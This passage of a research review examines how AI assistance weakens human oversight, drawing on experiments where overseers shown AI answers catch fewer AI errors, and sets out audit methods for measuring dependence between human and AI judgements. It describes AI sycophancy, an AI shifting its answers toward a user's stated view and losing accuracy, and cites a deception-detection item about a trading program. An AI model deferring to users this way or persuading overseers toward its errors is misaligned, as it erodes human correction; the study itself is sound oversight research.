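The corrections involved particular kinds of mistake. On robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe instructions that people refused, while people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. When the two disagreed on the cultural questions, which usually had one true answer, people were mostly right if Sonnet had marked several answers true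 (96 to 23) and mostly wrong if it had marked just one (20 to 133).

An ordinary overseer should expect fewer opportunities to correct the AI than this. Shi and colleagues left out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, because a nearly perfect AI leaves people little to correct. Committees were also more accurate than individuals, answering 71% of the held-out cultural questions correctly compared with 60%.

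### How help from the AI reduces corrections

In one kind of help, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people wouldn't simply pick the top one. In the other kind, Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could edit Gemini's answers and reviewed the final response.

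The table combines the published results with figures calculated from them. It compares each kind of help with the model that provided it.

| Of 100 items | Alone, compared with Sonnet | With Sonnet's candidate answers | Alone, compared with Gemini | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8 | 54.6 | 49.2 | 56.5 |
| People right, AI wrong | 12.7 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| People wrong, AI right | 15.5 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
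| Both wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
| People's accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Correction rate | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Error correlation φ | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

People's overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With either kind of help, their errors became correlated with the model's at least as strongly as the two models' errors are with each other. An organisation that added a human reviewer to get a different perspective would have lost much of that perspective by showing the reviewer the AI's output.

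Average accuracy changed little because people improved on the items the AI got right, which offset most of their loss on the items it got wrong. With Sonnet's candidates, they gained 7.3 percentage points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right, which added 4.8 points to their average. They lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which subtracted 5.6 and left a net drop of 0.8 points.

Average accuracy can be even more misleading when the AI is more accurate. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of items, and people working alone are as accurate on the items it gets right and the items it gets wrong as the committees were on the corresponding items for Sonnet. Their overall accuracy would be about 74%. If they copied the AI every time, their accuracy would rise to 95%, but their correction rate would fall to zero.

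In safety judgements, people's accuracy also fell on detailed plans that a robot should have refused, from 89.7% when they worked alone to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. They became more accurate on safe plans because they accepted more plans of both kinds.

When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another listed candidate was right, only 11% of the people who chose a listed candidate picked the right one on a test of detecting deception, and 16% did on the test about users' preferences. People couldn't see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so its reasons probably persuaded them.

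In one item, a trading program bought shares after getting insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The answer key classed the report as not deceptive, and all three people who judged it alone agreed. Sonnet's panel included an argument that the program was trying to "obscure the true basis for the trade", and a weaker case for the other side. All three people who saw the panel called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than those who judged it alone.

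On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person. Its confident answers could lead people to mistakes that Gemini didn't make. For a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was correct, but people saw only its subtasks. The three people who answered it each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

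These comparisons aren't strictly causal, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and their records don't show that people were assigned at random. Some groups were also small; only 11 people judged the robot tasks unaided, compared with 43 who had subtasks. Small differences in data processing can also affect the results. An early version of the software discarded 25.8% of unaided answers to the cultural questions because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. Before the researchers fixed it, this error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions.

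A difference in ability between the groups probably doesn't explain the main result. Less able people should do worse on all items, but the people with help did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as they would if they deferred to it. It's harder to tell which kind of help did more harm, because Sonnet provided one and Gemini the other. On two datasets, the models had web search when the researchers tested them but not when helping people, so people sometimes saw worse answers than the ones in the comparison. This may partly explain why candidate answers reduced accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions.

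### Choosing between the person and the AI

If people and AI fail on different items, a system could collect both answers and choose between them, which researchers call routing. A router that uses the AI's answer by default gains accuracy when it switches from a wrong AI answer to a correct human one, and loses accuracy when it does the reverse. People and Sonnet disagreed on 28.2 of every 100 items, and people were right on only 12.7 of those 28.2. Switching to the human answer in randomly chosen disputes would therefore reduce accuracy, so the router has to identify the disputes in which people are right.

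Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Across all held-out items, the best rule for unaided people and Sonnet scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and the 79.1% that perfect selection would have scored.

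Most of the routers relied on confidence, which is only a rough guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for humans, when their confidence is measured by agreement within the committee. Adjusting the confidence figures so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time doesn't solve this, because it mostly leaves the answers in the same order.

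Routers, which choose between the person's answer and the AI's, are least useful when the AI is confidently wrong. One rule took five answers from the AI to the same question and chose whichever side was more consistent, with ties going to the AI. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people got right, so the rule rejected all 39 corrections. With Gemini, a rule based on a confidence threshold chose the AI on 98% of questions and used only 15 of 418 available human corrections. A third rule, fitted by logistic regression, always chose Gemini and so used none.

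Giving people AI help before routing made the problem worse. A router already chooses the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of items, so it benefits little when people become more accurate where the AI is right. People are useful mainly where the AI is wrong, and the AI's help made them less accurate on those items. People who had worked through subtasks were also more confident, so the router chose their answers more often.

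An earlier study by some of the same researchers also found little benefit from routing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared over 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. Accuracy was 49.9% for the people and 68.9% for the AI, and the people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study was too small to tell whether this 0.4-point gain was real. On the three tests of deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

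Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for 191 questions on which it was least confident. On the questions used for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But people didn't get much better at catching the AI's errors. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

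Candidate answers did not help with the AI's errors in Xu and colleagues' study and did serious harm in Shi and colleagues' study. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues selected questions that were hard for the AI, and most people initially got them wrong, so the AI's answers could overturn few correct judgements. Shi and colleagues showed people the AI's answers on every item, including those where the AI was confidently wrong and people would have been right without it.

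Subtasks also gave mixed results in the earlier study. They helped with questions that divide naturally into parts, such as finding several facts, but not at all with detecting deception. For a suspicious conversation that was superficially about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so a person could answer every subtask correctly without checking for deception.

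### Radiologists and photographs

Some experiments measure how far AI advice moves people's beliefs by recording those beliefs before and after the advice. In one such experiment, Agarwal and three colleagues reported in 2023 that AI predictions, such as a probability of pneumonia, didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, they attributed this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own reading, although both depended on the same X-ray.

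Low trust in the AI can offset the error of counting shared evidence twice when the AI agrees, but not when it disagrees. In the dependent column of the reviewer's original table, the AI's agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 2, although she would expect 4 if she thought the AI was independent. If she gives the AI half weight by taking the square root of 4, she uses 2 and ends at the correct 82%. When the AI disagrees, half weight lowers her confidence in her own answer from 70% to 54%, so she keeps it. But she is right in only 27% of those disputes, so she should have accepted the AI's objections.

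*Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports a July 2026 experiment with a simpler task. For each of 160 photographs, 377 people estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. They then saw a message from an AI, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. People were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, so they would have been right much more often if they had always adopted the AI's answer.

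People's first judgements correlated at only 0.233 with the AI's recommendations, and the two agreed on 62.5% of photographs. Together, the accuracy and agreement figures imply a lower correlation between their errors (φ of about 0.15). People were initially right on roughly 49% of the photographs the AI got wrong, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent of the AI's. These human and AI judgements are among the most independent in any of the experiments, perhaps because the AI was an older image classifier trained only to guess ages.

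Participants left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time. The AI had often agreed with them, but they also kept their estimate in at least 43% of the cases where it disagreed. The share is 43% if they never changed an estimate when the AI agreed, and higher if they sometimes did.

The size of the change depended on how sure participants had been. People who were nearly certain that someone was under 21 gave an average probability of 2.5% that the person was older, and raised it to 31.8% when the AI disagreed. If they had trusted their first estimate and treated the AI as independent, Bayes' rule would have given only about 7%, so by that standard they overreacted. People who had been close to 50% underreacted by the same standard, moving about 8 points towards an AI that contradicted them when the calculation gives about 24.

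The large changes may have been sensible, because many participants were too confident. About one in seven estimates was between 96% and 100%, although people were right less than two-thirds of the time. Someone who realises that her near-certainty is unreliable should change her estimate by more than Bayes' rule would imply if her first estimate were taken at face value. The small changes near 50% are harder to defend. The same researchers reanalysed the radiologists' data and found suggestive evidence of a similar pattern, with larger changes when a fairly certain AI prediction contradicted a confident radiologist.

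### Pathologists and film questions

Pathologists in another experiment gave the AI much more weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time seeing an AI's estimate. In their final estimates, they gave an average weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's.

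Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a number one has just seen. But a weight of 0.44 isn't necessarily a mistake, because if two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best combination is a simple average, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The experts' average error did fall with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had plenty of time and from 15.3 to 12.2 under a ten-second countdown. The experts also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly, and this is stronger evidence of a bias.

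Average error improved with the AI's advice, but the results look less favourable when the researchers count decisions. DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so it matters which side of that threshold an estimate falls on. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. These switches corrected 29 wrong decisions and overturned 38 correct ones. Some experts would have switched anyway when they judged an image for the second time, but no group repeated the task unaided, so it's impossible to say how many.

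Time pressure increased the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. It didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct decision, but in those cases the experts' average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

Advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that a small language model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could consult the model declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment,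 the rates were 35% without AI and 1% when the model's answer appeared automatically.

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When participants were not paid for accuracy, 27.5% of responses were correct in the groups without AI and 9.2% in the groups with it. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some correct answers, as well as some responses in which people would have admitted they didn't know. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

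An "I don't know" is useful to an overseer because it marks an item that needs another look. If the person who was unsure sees the AI's answer and confidently agrees with it, the record will contain two matching judgments, and nobody will have a reason to check further.

The experiment doesn't show that people were unreasonable to follow the model. They couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong, and a language model is often more reliable than someone's memory of a film. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, which makes answering worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. With the AI, their average confidence was 74, so answering made sense given their mistaken belief in the model's answers. Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent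 when the AI is usually right.

Payment made people slightly more careful. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI consulted it less often, and their rate of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, while people with the same stakes but no AI declined 41% of the time.

### Too much reliance or too little

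The results of these experiments seem to contradict one another. People followed the AI too readily on safety tasks and film questions, while the radiologists and the people judging photographs gave it too little weight. ChatBench's estimates of trust were also low.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure reliance. A study that looks at the AI's errors will find over-reliance if people follow any of them, and a study that compares people with a more accurate AI will find under-reliance if they don't follow it completely. The same people can do both. With Sonnet's candidate answers, people missed nearly four-fifths of its errors and were also wrong on 16% of the items it got right. Telling them to trust the AI more would reduce their mistakes on those items, but they would probably catch even fewer of its errors, and telling them to trust it less would have the opposite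 effects. To improve on both, they would have to get better at recognising which of its answers are wrong.

There are also real differences in behaviour, and they seem to follow the design of the tasks.

| Task | When people gave their own answer | What the AI gave them | How they responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety items | Only after the advice | Candidate answers with reasons, or completed subtasks | Corrected about two-fifths fewer errors |
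| Film details | Only after any advice | A short answer | Almost never said "I don't know" |
| Tumour cells | Two weeks before the advice | An estimate with explanations | Gave the AI nearly half the weight |
| Ages in photographs | Seconds before the advice | A one-line recommendation | Left 79% of estimates unchanged |

People relied on the AI least when they had just recorded their own judgement. ChatBench fits this pattern, since its workers also answered alone before consulting the AI. People who have just committed to an answer have something to defend and can see when the AI disagrees, while those who read the AI's answer first may never find out what they would have thought without it. The behaviour of the pathologists, who had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, falls between these cases.

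People probably also rely on the AI more when they know less about the subject. Anyone can guess a stranger's age, but few people remember the hairstyle of a minor film character, and someone with no answer of her own has nothing to weigh against the AI's. Consistent with this, experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and in the photograph judgements, people who were more confident in their own estimates gave the AI less weight.

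The form of the advice may contribute too. "More likely Over 21" gives no reasons, so it can't make a wrong answer persuasive the way Sonnet's explanation of the trading report did. Whether the advice is labelled as human or AI seems less important. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people received identical advice under either label, and found that they responded similarly to both.

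None of these experiments varied one feature while holding the others fixed, so it isn't clear how much each feature matters. Reliance was lowest in the task that combined an immediate judgement, a familiar subject and advice without reasons. The film questions involved neither an immediate judgement nor a familiar subject. People over-relied on the AI's answers to them even though those answers were short, so over-reliance doesn't require long explanations.

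## How to measure the dependence in one human–AI pair

In these experiments, the correlation between people's errors and an AI's ranged from about 0.15 for the photographs to 0.68 for people who worked through Gemini's subtasks. An organisation can find out where its own staff and AI fall in that range by auditing past cases whose outcomes it now knows, but not from published averages.

### Five records for each item

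Kong and colleagues need four records to estimate the quantities in their model: the person's judgement alone, the AI's alone, the person's judgement with the AI's help, and the truth. Those four don't reveal whether the AI followed the person, so an audit should add a fifth. For each item, the organisation records:

1. the user's unaided judgement
2. the AI's blind answer, from a new conversation that doesn't mention her view
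3. the AI's exposed answer to the same question with her view included
4. her final judgement after reading the exposed answer
5. the truth

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgement and blind answer, both marked against the truth | Dependence from shared evidence, shared background and item difficulty |
| Blind answer and exposed answer | The effect of her view on the AI |
| Unaided judgement and final judgement | The effect of the AI on her |
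| Final judgement and truth, where she and the exposed AI disagreed | How well she settles disputes |

The blind and exposed prompts should differ only in whether they include her view. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how a stray difference between prompts can look like dependence. Repeated answers from one model to the same estimation question were practically uncorrelated once the analysis accounted for the question and the run. When it didn't account for the run, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, because some runs had used different versions of the prompt. An AI may also change its answer by chance, so it's worth asking the blind question twice and counting how often the answer changes.

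The human records need similar care. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the unaided group mistakenly included older judgements, so it had about seven answers per question while the groups with AI help had about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the extra answers made the unaided group look better than it was. This reversed the apparent effect of the AI's help until the researchers removed the extra answers.

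An audit that requires an overseer to record her own answer before seeing the AI's may lead her to rely on the AI less and catch more errors than she does in her normal work. The organisation could instead split the items at random, have her judge one half unaided and the other half after reading the AI's output, and compare her correction rates on the two halves.

### A constructed example

The figures in this example are invented. A user judges 1,000 yes/no items and is right on 700.

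| | Blind AI | Exposed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her when she is right (of 700) | 600 | 665 |
| Agrees with her when she is wrong (of 300) | 100 | 220 |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 74.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of its agreement | 2.57 | 1.30 |
| Chance that she is right if it agrees | 86% | 75% |
| Share of her errors it contradicts | 67% | 27% |
| Share of its errors on which she is right | 50% | 14% |
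| Error correlation φ | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The likelihood ratio for the blind AI is 600/700 divided by 100/300. The blind correlation of 0.22 reflects shared evidence, shared background and item difficulty. It can't come from influence, because neither party had seen the other's answer. The rise to 0.72 reflects direct influence. Difficulty can't explain it, because the items are the same in both columns.

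Some of that influence could be a legitimate use of her opinion as evidence. But an AI that weighed her opinion correctly shouldn't become less accurate on average, and this one gained 65 right answers by following her and lost 120. To separate deference to the user from ordinary use of an opinion, an organisation could add a prompt that attributes the same view to a third party, as Atwell and colleagues did.

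The exposed AI disagrees with her less often than the blind AI does, but its objections are about as reliable. She is right in 35 of her 115 disputes with the exposed AI, or 30%, compared with 33% of her disputes with the blind AI.

The example also gives a fairer standard for her final judgements. If she settled every disagreement with the AI correctly, she would be right on 90% of items with the blind AI but only 78% with the exposed one. If her final accuracy with the exposed AI is 76%, she is therefore close to the best she could do with the answers she received. A manager who knew only that the AI is 80% accurate on its own might wrongly conclude that she uses it badly. The organisation should change what the AI sees before retraining her.

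Reading the 100 errors that she shares with the blind AI may suggest why they share them. When all nine of Kohli's AI judges were wrong about how two sentences were related, 51% of the mistakes were false reports of a contradiction, although contradiction was the right label for only 16.5% of the items. This suggests a shared tendency to over-report contradictions. If the shared errors instead came from a few unreliable documents, the organisation would do better to look for other evidence.

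### Does the human know anything the AI doesn't?

A person can be less accurate than an AI and still know something useful that it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this and applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. The test, called ExpertTest, asks whether the doctors' decisions predict outcomes in a way that those nine facts can't explain:

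1. Find pairs of patients who are identical, or nearly so, on the nine facts.
2. Count the doctors' errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled datasets in which the decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If the doctors had only the nine facts to go on, they couldn't tell the two patients in an identical pair apart, and swapping their decisions would help as often as it hurt. With 1,000 identical pairs, a swap would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two, so the doctors clearly knew something that the score left out. One possibility is whether a patient was taking blood thinners. Yet their decisions were right only 55% of the time, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right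 79% of the time. (Much of the gap comes from caution. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and missed hardly any who needed care.)

A null result can mean that the human adds nothing, or that too few pairs differed in both decision and outcome, since only those pairs are informative. With 100 pairs, Alur and colleagues had only six of these, split five to one, for a p-value of 0.061. With 500 pairs, the p-value was below 0.001. An auditor who stopped at 100 might have wrongly concluded that the doctors added nothing.

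When the inputs are long documents, no two are alike, so an auditor can't match items on their inputs but could pair items on which the blind AI gave the same answer with the same confidence. A positive result would then show that the user adds information to this particular AI's answer, though a better AI might extract the same information from the same documents. Poorly matched pairs can also produce a false positive.

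The test assumes that the human's decision doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption fails for a college adviser, whose advice is meant to change what happens to the student. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to such cases by checking whether advisers' actions and students' later outcomes are related after accounting for the administrative data. Such a relationship is necessary for the advice to be expertly targeted but doesn't prove that it was.

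### How much is the information worth?

ExpertTest detects added information without saying how much it could improve decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure this against a rational benchmark. They imagine a decision-maker who knows how often each combination of signals goes with each outcome and always makes the choice with the best expected payoff. If R is that decision-maker's average payoff, the value of the AI's answer to someone who already has the user's judgement is

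R(user's judgement and AI's answer) − R(user's judgement)

To estimate how much the AI's advice adds to the user's own judgement, an auditor fits one statistical model that predicts the truth from the user's judgement alone and another that predicts it from the judgement and the advice together. For each item, the auditor finds the best decision under each model, then averages the difference in payoff across items. The auditor should score the models on items that weren't used to fit them and check that their probabilities are well calibrated. Otherwise, overfitting may make the advice seem more informative than it is.

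In the constructed example, suppose that each right answer scores one point and that accuracy doesn't depend on whether the right answer is yes or no. The user's judgement alone scores 70 points per 100 items. Adding the AI's blind answer raises this to 80, and adding its exposed answer raises it to 74.5. Showing the AI her view therefore cuts her gain from its answer by more than half, from 10 points to 4.5.

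In the other direction, her judgement adds nothing to a yes/no decision by someone who already has the blind AI's answer. The AI is right in 200 of their 300 disputes, so the best rule is always to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the term "value of rational complementation" for the gain an ideal decision-maker gets from having both parties instead of the better one alone, and here that gain is zero. ExpertTest would still detect her contribution, given enough pairs, because she agrees with 75% of the AI's right answers and only 50% of its wrong ones. Her agreement raises the chance that the AI is right from 80% to 86%, and her dissent lowers it to 67%. This would be useful if the organisation could send doubtful items for a further check. The payoff should therefore include every option the organisation has, and it helps to record confidence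 as well as verdicts.

Guo and colleagues point out that a value near zero can mean either that the signal has little to do with the outcome or that the other party's decisions already reflect it. Computing the value of the signal alone distinguishes the two cases. If an AI's answers are valuable alone but add nothing to the user's judgement, they are redundant for that user, though they might help someone else.

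A high value does not guarantee that people will benefit. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices and then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. Two AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants. In theory, combining that AI's estimates with people's own could have reduced the average percentage error by 4.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the other AI. In practice, errors fell by 6.2 points with that AI and 6.0 with the other, so most of its advantage went unused. The actual reductions were larger than the theoretical ones because the theoretical figures start from an ideal use of people's first estimates.

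The same measure works on the fourth record, the user's final judgement. In data on detecting faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and unaided people's judgements about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so most of the information in the AI's predictions did not reach their final judgements.

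### Items that are hard for everyone

Differences in item difficulty alone could produce the whole blind correlation of 0.22 in the constructed example, for example if half the items are easy, half are hard, and the errors are independent within each half.

| | Easy (500) | Hard (500) |
|---|---|---|
| User wrong | 25 | 275 |
| Blind AI wrong | 20 | 180 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 99 |
| Share of the AI's errors on which she is right | 95% | 45% |

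The totals are the same as before and her correction rate is still 50% overall, but φ is zero in each half. A second checker with the same ability but a different education would do no better here, though more time or more skill on the hard items might help.

Sorting items by difficulty requires a measure of difficulty, which researchers often infer from how many of the tested models get an item wrong. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried this on the two collections of test results that Kim and colleagues had used to show that language models make the same mistakes. After accounting for each model's estimated ability and each item's estimated difficulty, they found that most of the apparent dependence disappeared and some correlations became slightly negative.

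That isn't reassuring, because the difficulty estimates can't be trusted. If every model in a sample makes the same mistake, the method attributes the mistake to the question's difficulty. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models looked almost independent, but the correlations among them reappeared as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the items can explain away any dependence.

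This problem is worst when an auditor has only one person and one AI, because any item that both miss will look hard. The difficulty measure therefore has to come from outside the pair. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses the error rate of a nationwide cohort of exam candidates, which doesn't depend on any of the models it tests. For a human–AI pair, this measure is only partly external, because the candidates may have learned the same faulty rule as the user. If so, a question that exposes the rule will count as difficult, and adjusting for difficulty will hide a mistake that comes from shared background. It seems safest to report φ both with and without the adjustment. Jo and colleagues similarly recommend choosing several defensible baselines on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

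### When the answer key is wrong

As with pairs of AI models, random mistakes in the answer key can make the user and the AI look more dependent than they are. A key written by someone who shares their misconceptions makes them look less dependent. Suppose the user and the blind AI both got 100 items wrong, and the expert who wrote the key made the same mistake on 40 of them. The audit would record those 40 as correct answers for both. The measured φ would fall from 0.22 to 0.11, and agreement would appear to be right 91% of the time instead of 86%.

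Even if only 3% of the key is wrong, and nobody knows where, the true number of shared errors could be from 70 to 130, and φ from about 0.14 to 0.27. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate. In this example, a key that was 90% accurate could account for all 100 shared errors. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calculates such ranges for medical tests judged against a fallible reference test. Assumptions about how the two tests' errors are related can narrow the ranges.

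The best protection is an answer key from a source unlike both the user and the AI. To evaluate AI models and radiologists' reports on chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues used blood test results, which a misreading of the image can't affect. A panel of AI judges is a much weaker choice. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten AI judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

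### When there is no answer key

An organisation can measure how the user's view affects the AI without knowing any right answers, by counting how often the two agree. In the constructed example, the AI agrees with the user on 700 items when it hasn't seen her view and 885 when it has. The organisation could run this part of the audit on thousands of items at little cost, including questions of taste or policy that have no right answer. Without an answer key, though, it can't tell whether the AI moved towards her good judgements or her bad ones.

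Agreement alone doesn't determine the blind correlation. If the two agree on 700 items out of 1,000, they made at least 300 errors between them, since one must be wrong in every dispute, but the 700 agreements could all be right or all be wrong. Adding more judges doesn't solve this. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, their answers alone put no limits on what share of the claims is true. Any pattern of answers could have come from judges who were all responding to something unrelated to the truth. Labels from a single fallible annotator also don't determine how well calibrated an AI's probabilities are. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) constructs two situations that produce identical data but have calibration errors of 1/8 and 5/32.

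Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates judges' error rates from their answers alone, but it normally assumes conditional independence, which the audit is supposed to test. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes a partial check for four classifiers. It estimates their accuracies from each group of three as if errors were independent, then checks whether the groups give consistent results. Inconsistent results are a warning of correlated errors, but consistent results don't rule them out. Four judges who all follow the same textbook, each with occasional random slips, would pass the check, and their estimated accuracies would actually measure how often each one follows the textbook.

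Some items therefore need trusted labels, but not all of them. Chen and colleagues show how a little outside calibration narrows the range of possible results. If a labelled sample establishes that the user and the blind AI are right at least 80% of the time when they agree, then at least 560 of their 700 agreements are right, however their errors depend on each other. They also advise against reducing the data to vote counts. In a test with three models labelling toxic text, keeping each model's answers separate roughly halved the range of possible results.

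An auditor could halve the labelling by checking all 300 disputes and a random 200 of the 700 agreements. The sample would contain about 29 shared errors on average, enough to estimate the total as 100, give or take 30. Labelling only the disputes, where an error is already visible, would miss every shared error.

### Open-ended answers

A report or a piece of code can be partly right, and two wrong versions can be wrong in different ways. Shi and colleagues included only tasks for which they could put the human's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer in the same format. An organisation can often do this by breaking a report into separate claims and asking whether each is true. But claims from one report aren't independent items, and the person who chooses them may leave out the ones that nobody thought to question. For answers that can't be split, the audit should at least record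 whether the human and the AI were wrong in the same way or in different ways, since only the latter shows up as a disagreement.

An AI often hedges once it has seen the user's view. It may go from "no" when blind to "there is a good case for this, with some caveats", and a yes/no record would either miss or exaggerate this change. A rating of how confident the answer sounds, like the one Botas and colleagues used, would capture it. If another AI does the rating, someone should check a sample by hand.

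Guo and colleagues' method can work with free text directly, since a statistical model can learn to predict the truth from a radiologist's written report. Measuring excess agreement in free text is harder because, according to Jo and colleagues, it remains unclear what baseline to use, such as how similar two independent essays should be.

### How many errors are enough

The precision of a correction rate depends on the number of AI errors in the audit, so adding items helps only if it adds errors. For a rate near one half, a rough 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of errors. In the constructed example, the blind AI made 200 errors and the user was right on 100 of them, so her correction rate is 50%, plus or minus 7 points. An audit of 200 items with the AI wrong on 5% of them would have contained only 10 errors. If she had caught five of those, the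 result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

To estimate the correction rate to within 10 percentage points, an auditor needs about 100 AI errors, which means 2,000 items if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and 10,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The auditor can use fewer items by selecting ones the AI is likely to get wrong, but the correction rate on those may not match the rate on ordinary work. Catching every error in a small audit doesn't show that an overseer is reliable, because one who catches 30 out of 30 could still miss up to about 10% of errors in the long run.

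The likelihood ratios are easier to estimate because they use all the items. With 1,000 items, the 95% intervals are about 2.2 to 3.0 for the blind AI and 1.2 to 1.4 for the exposed one. With 100 items in the same proportions, the intervals would overlap, at 1.5 to 4.3 and 1.0 to 1.6. Comparing the AI's blind and exposed answers item by item would probably still show its shift towards her view, since about 18 more of its 100 answers would agree with her after exposure.

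To see how much φ varies, the auditor can repeatedly draw 1,000 items at random from the audit, allowing repeats, and recalculate φ each time. Kohli used this method, called the bootstrap, to estimate that the effective number of votes of nine judges was between 2.07 and 2.31. If several items come from the same conversation or document, the auditor should draw whole conversations or documents instead. One of Shi and colleagues' datasets had 800 items from only 172 families of related conversations, and treating those items as independent could make the interval much too narrow.

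## Ways to make the two judgements more independent

Each cause of dependence needs its own remedy. Changing the prompt is usually the cheapest, and an organisation that has compared its AI's answers with and without seeing the user's view already knows how much it could gain from this change.

### Keeping the user's view from the AI

A user can ask a question instead of stating an opinion. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

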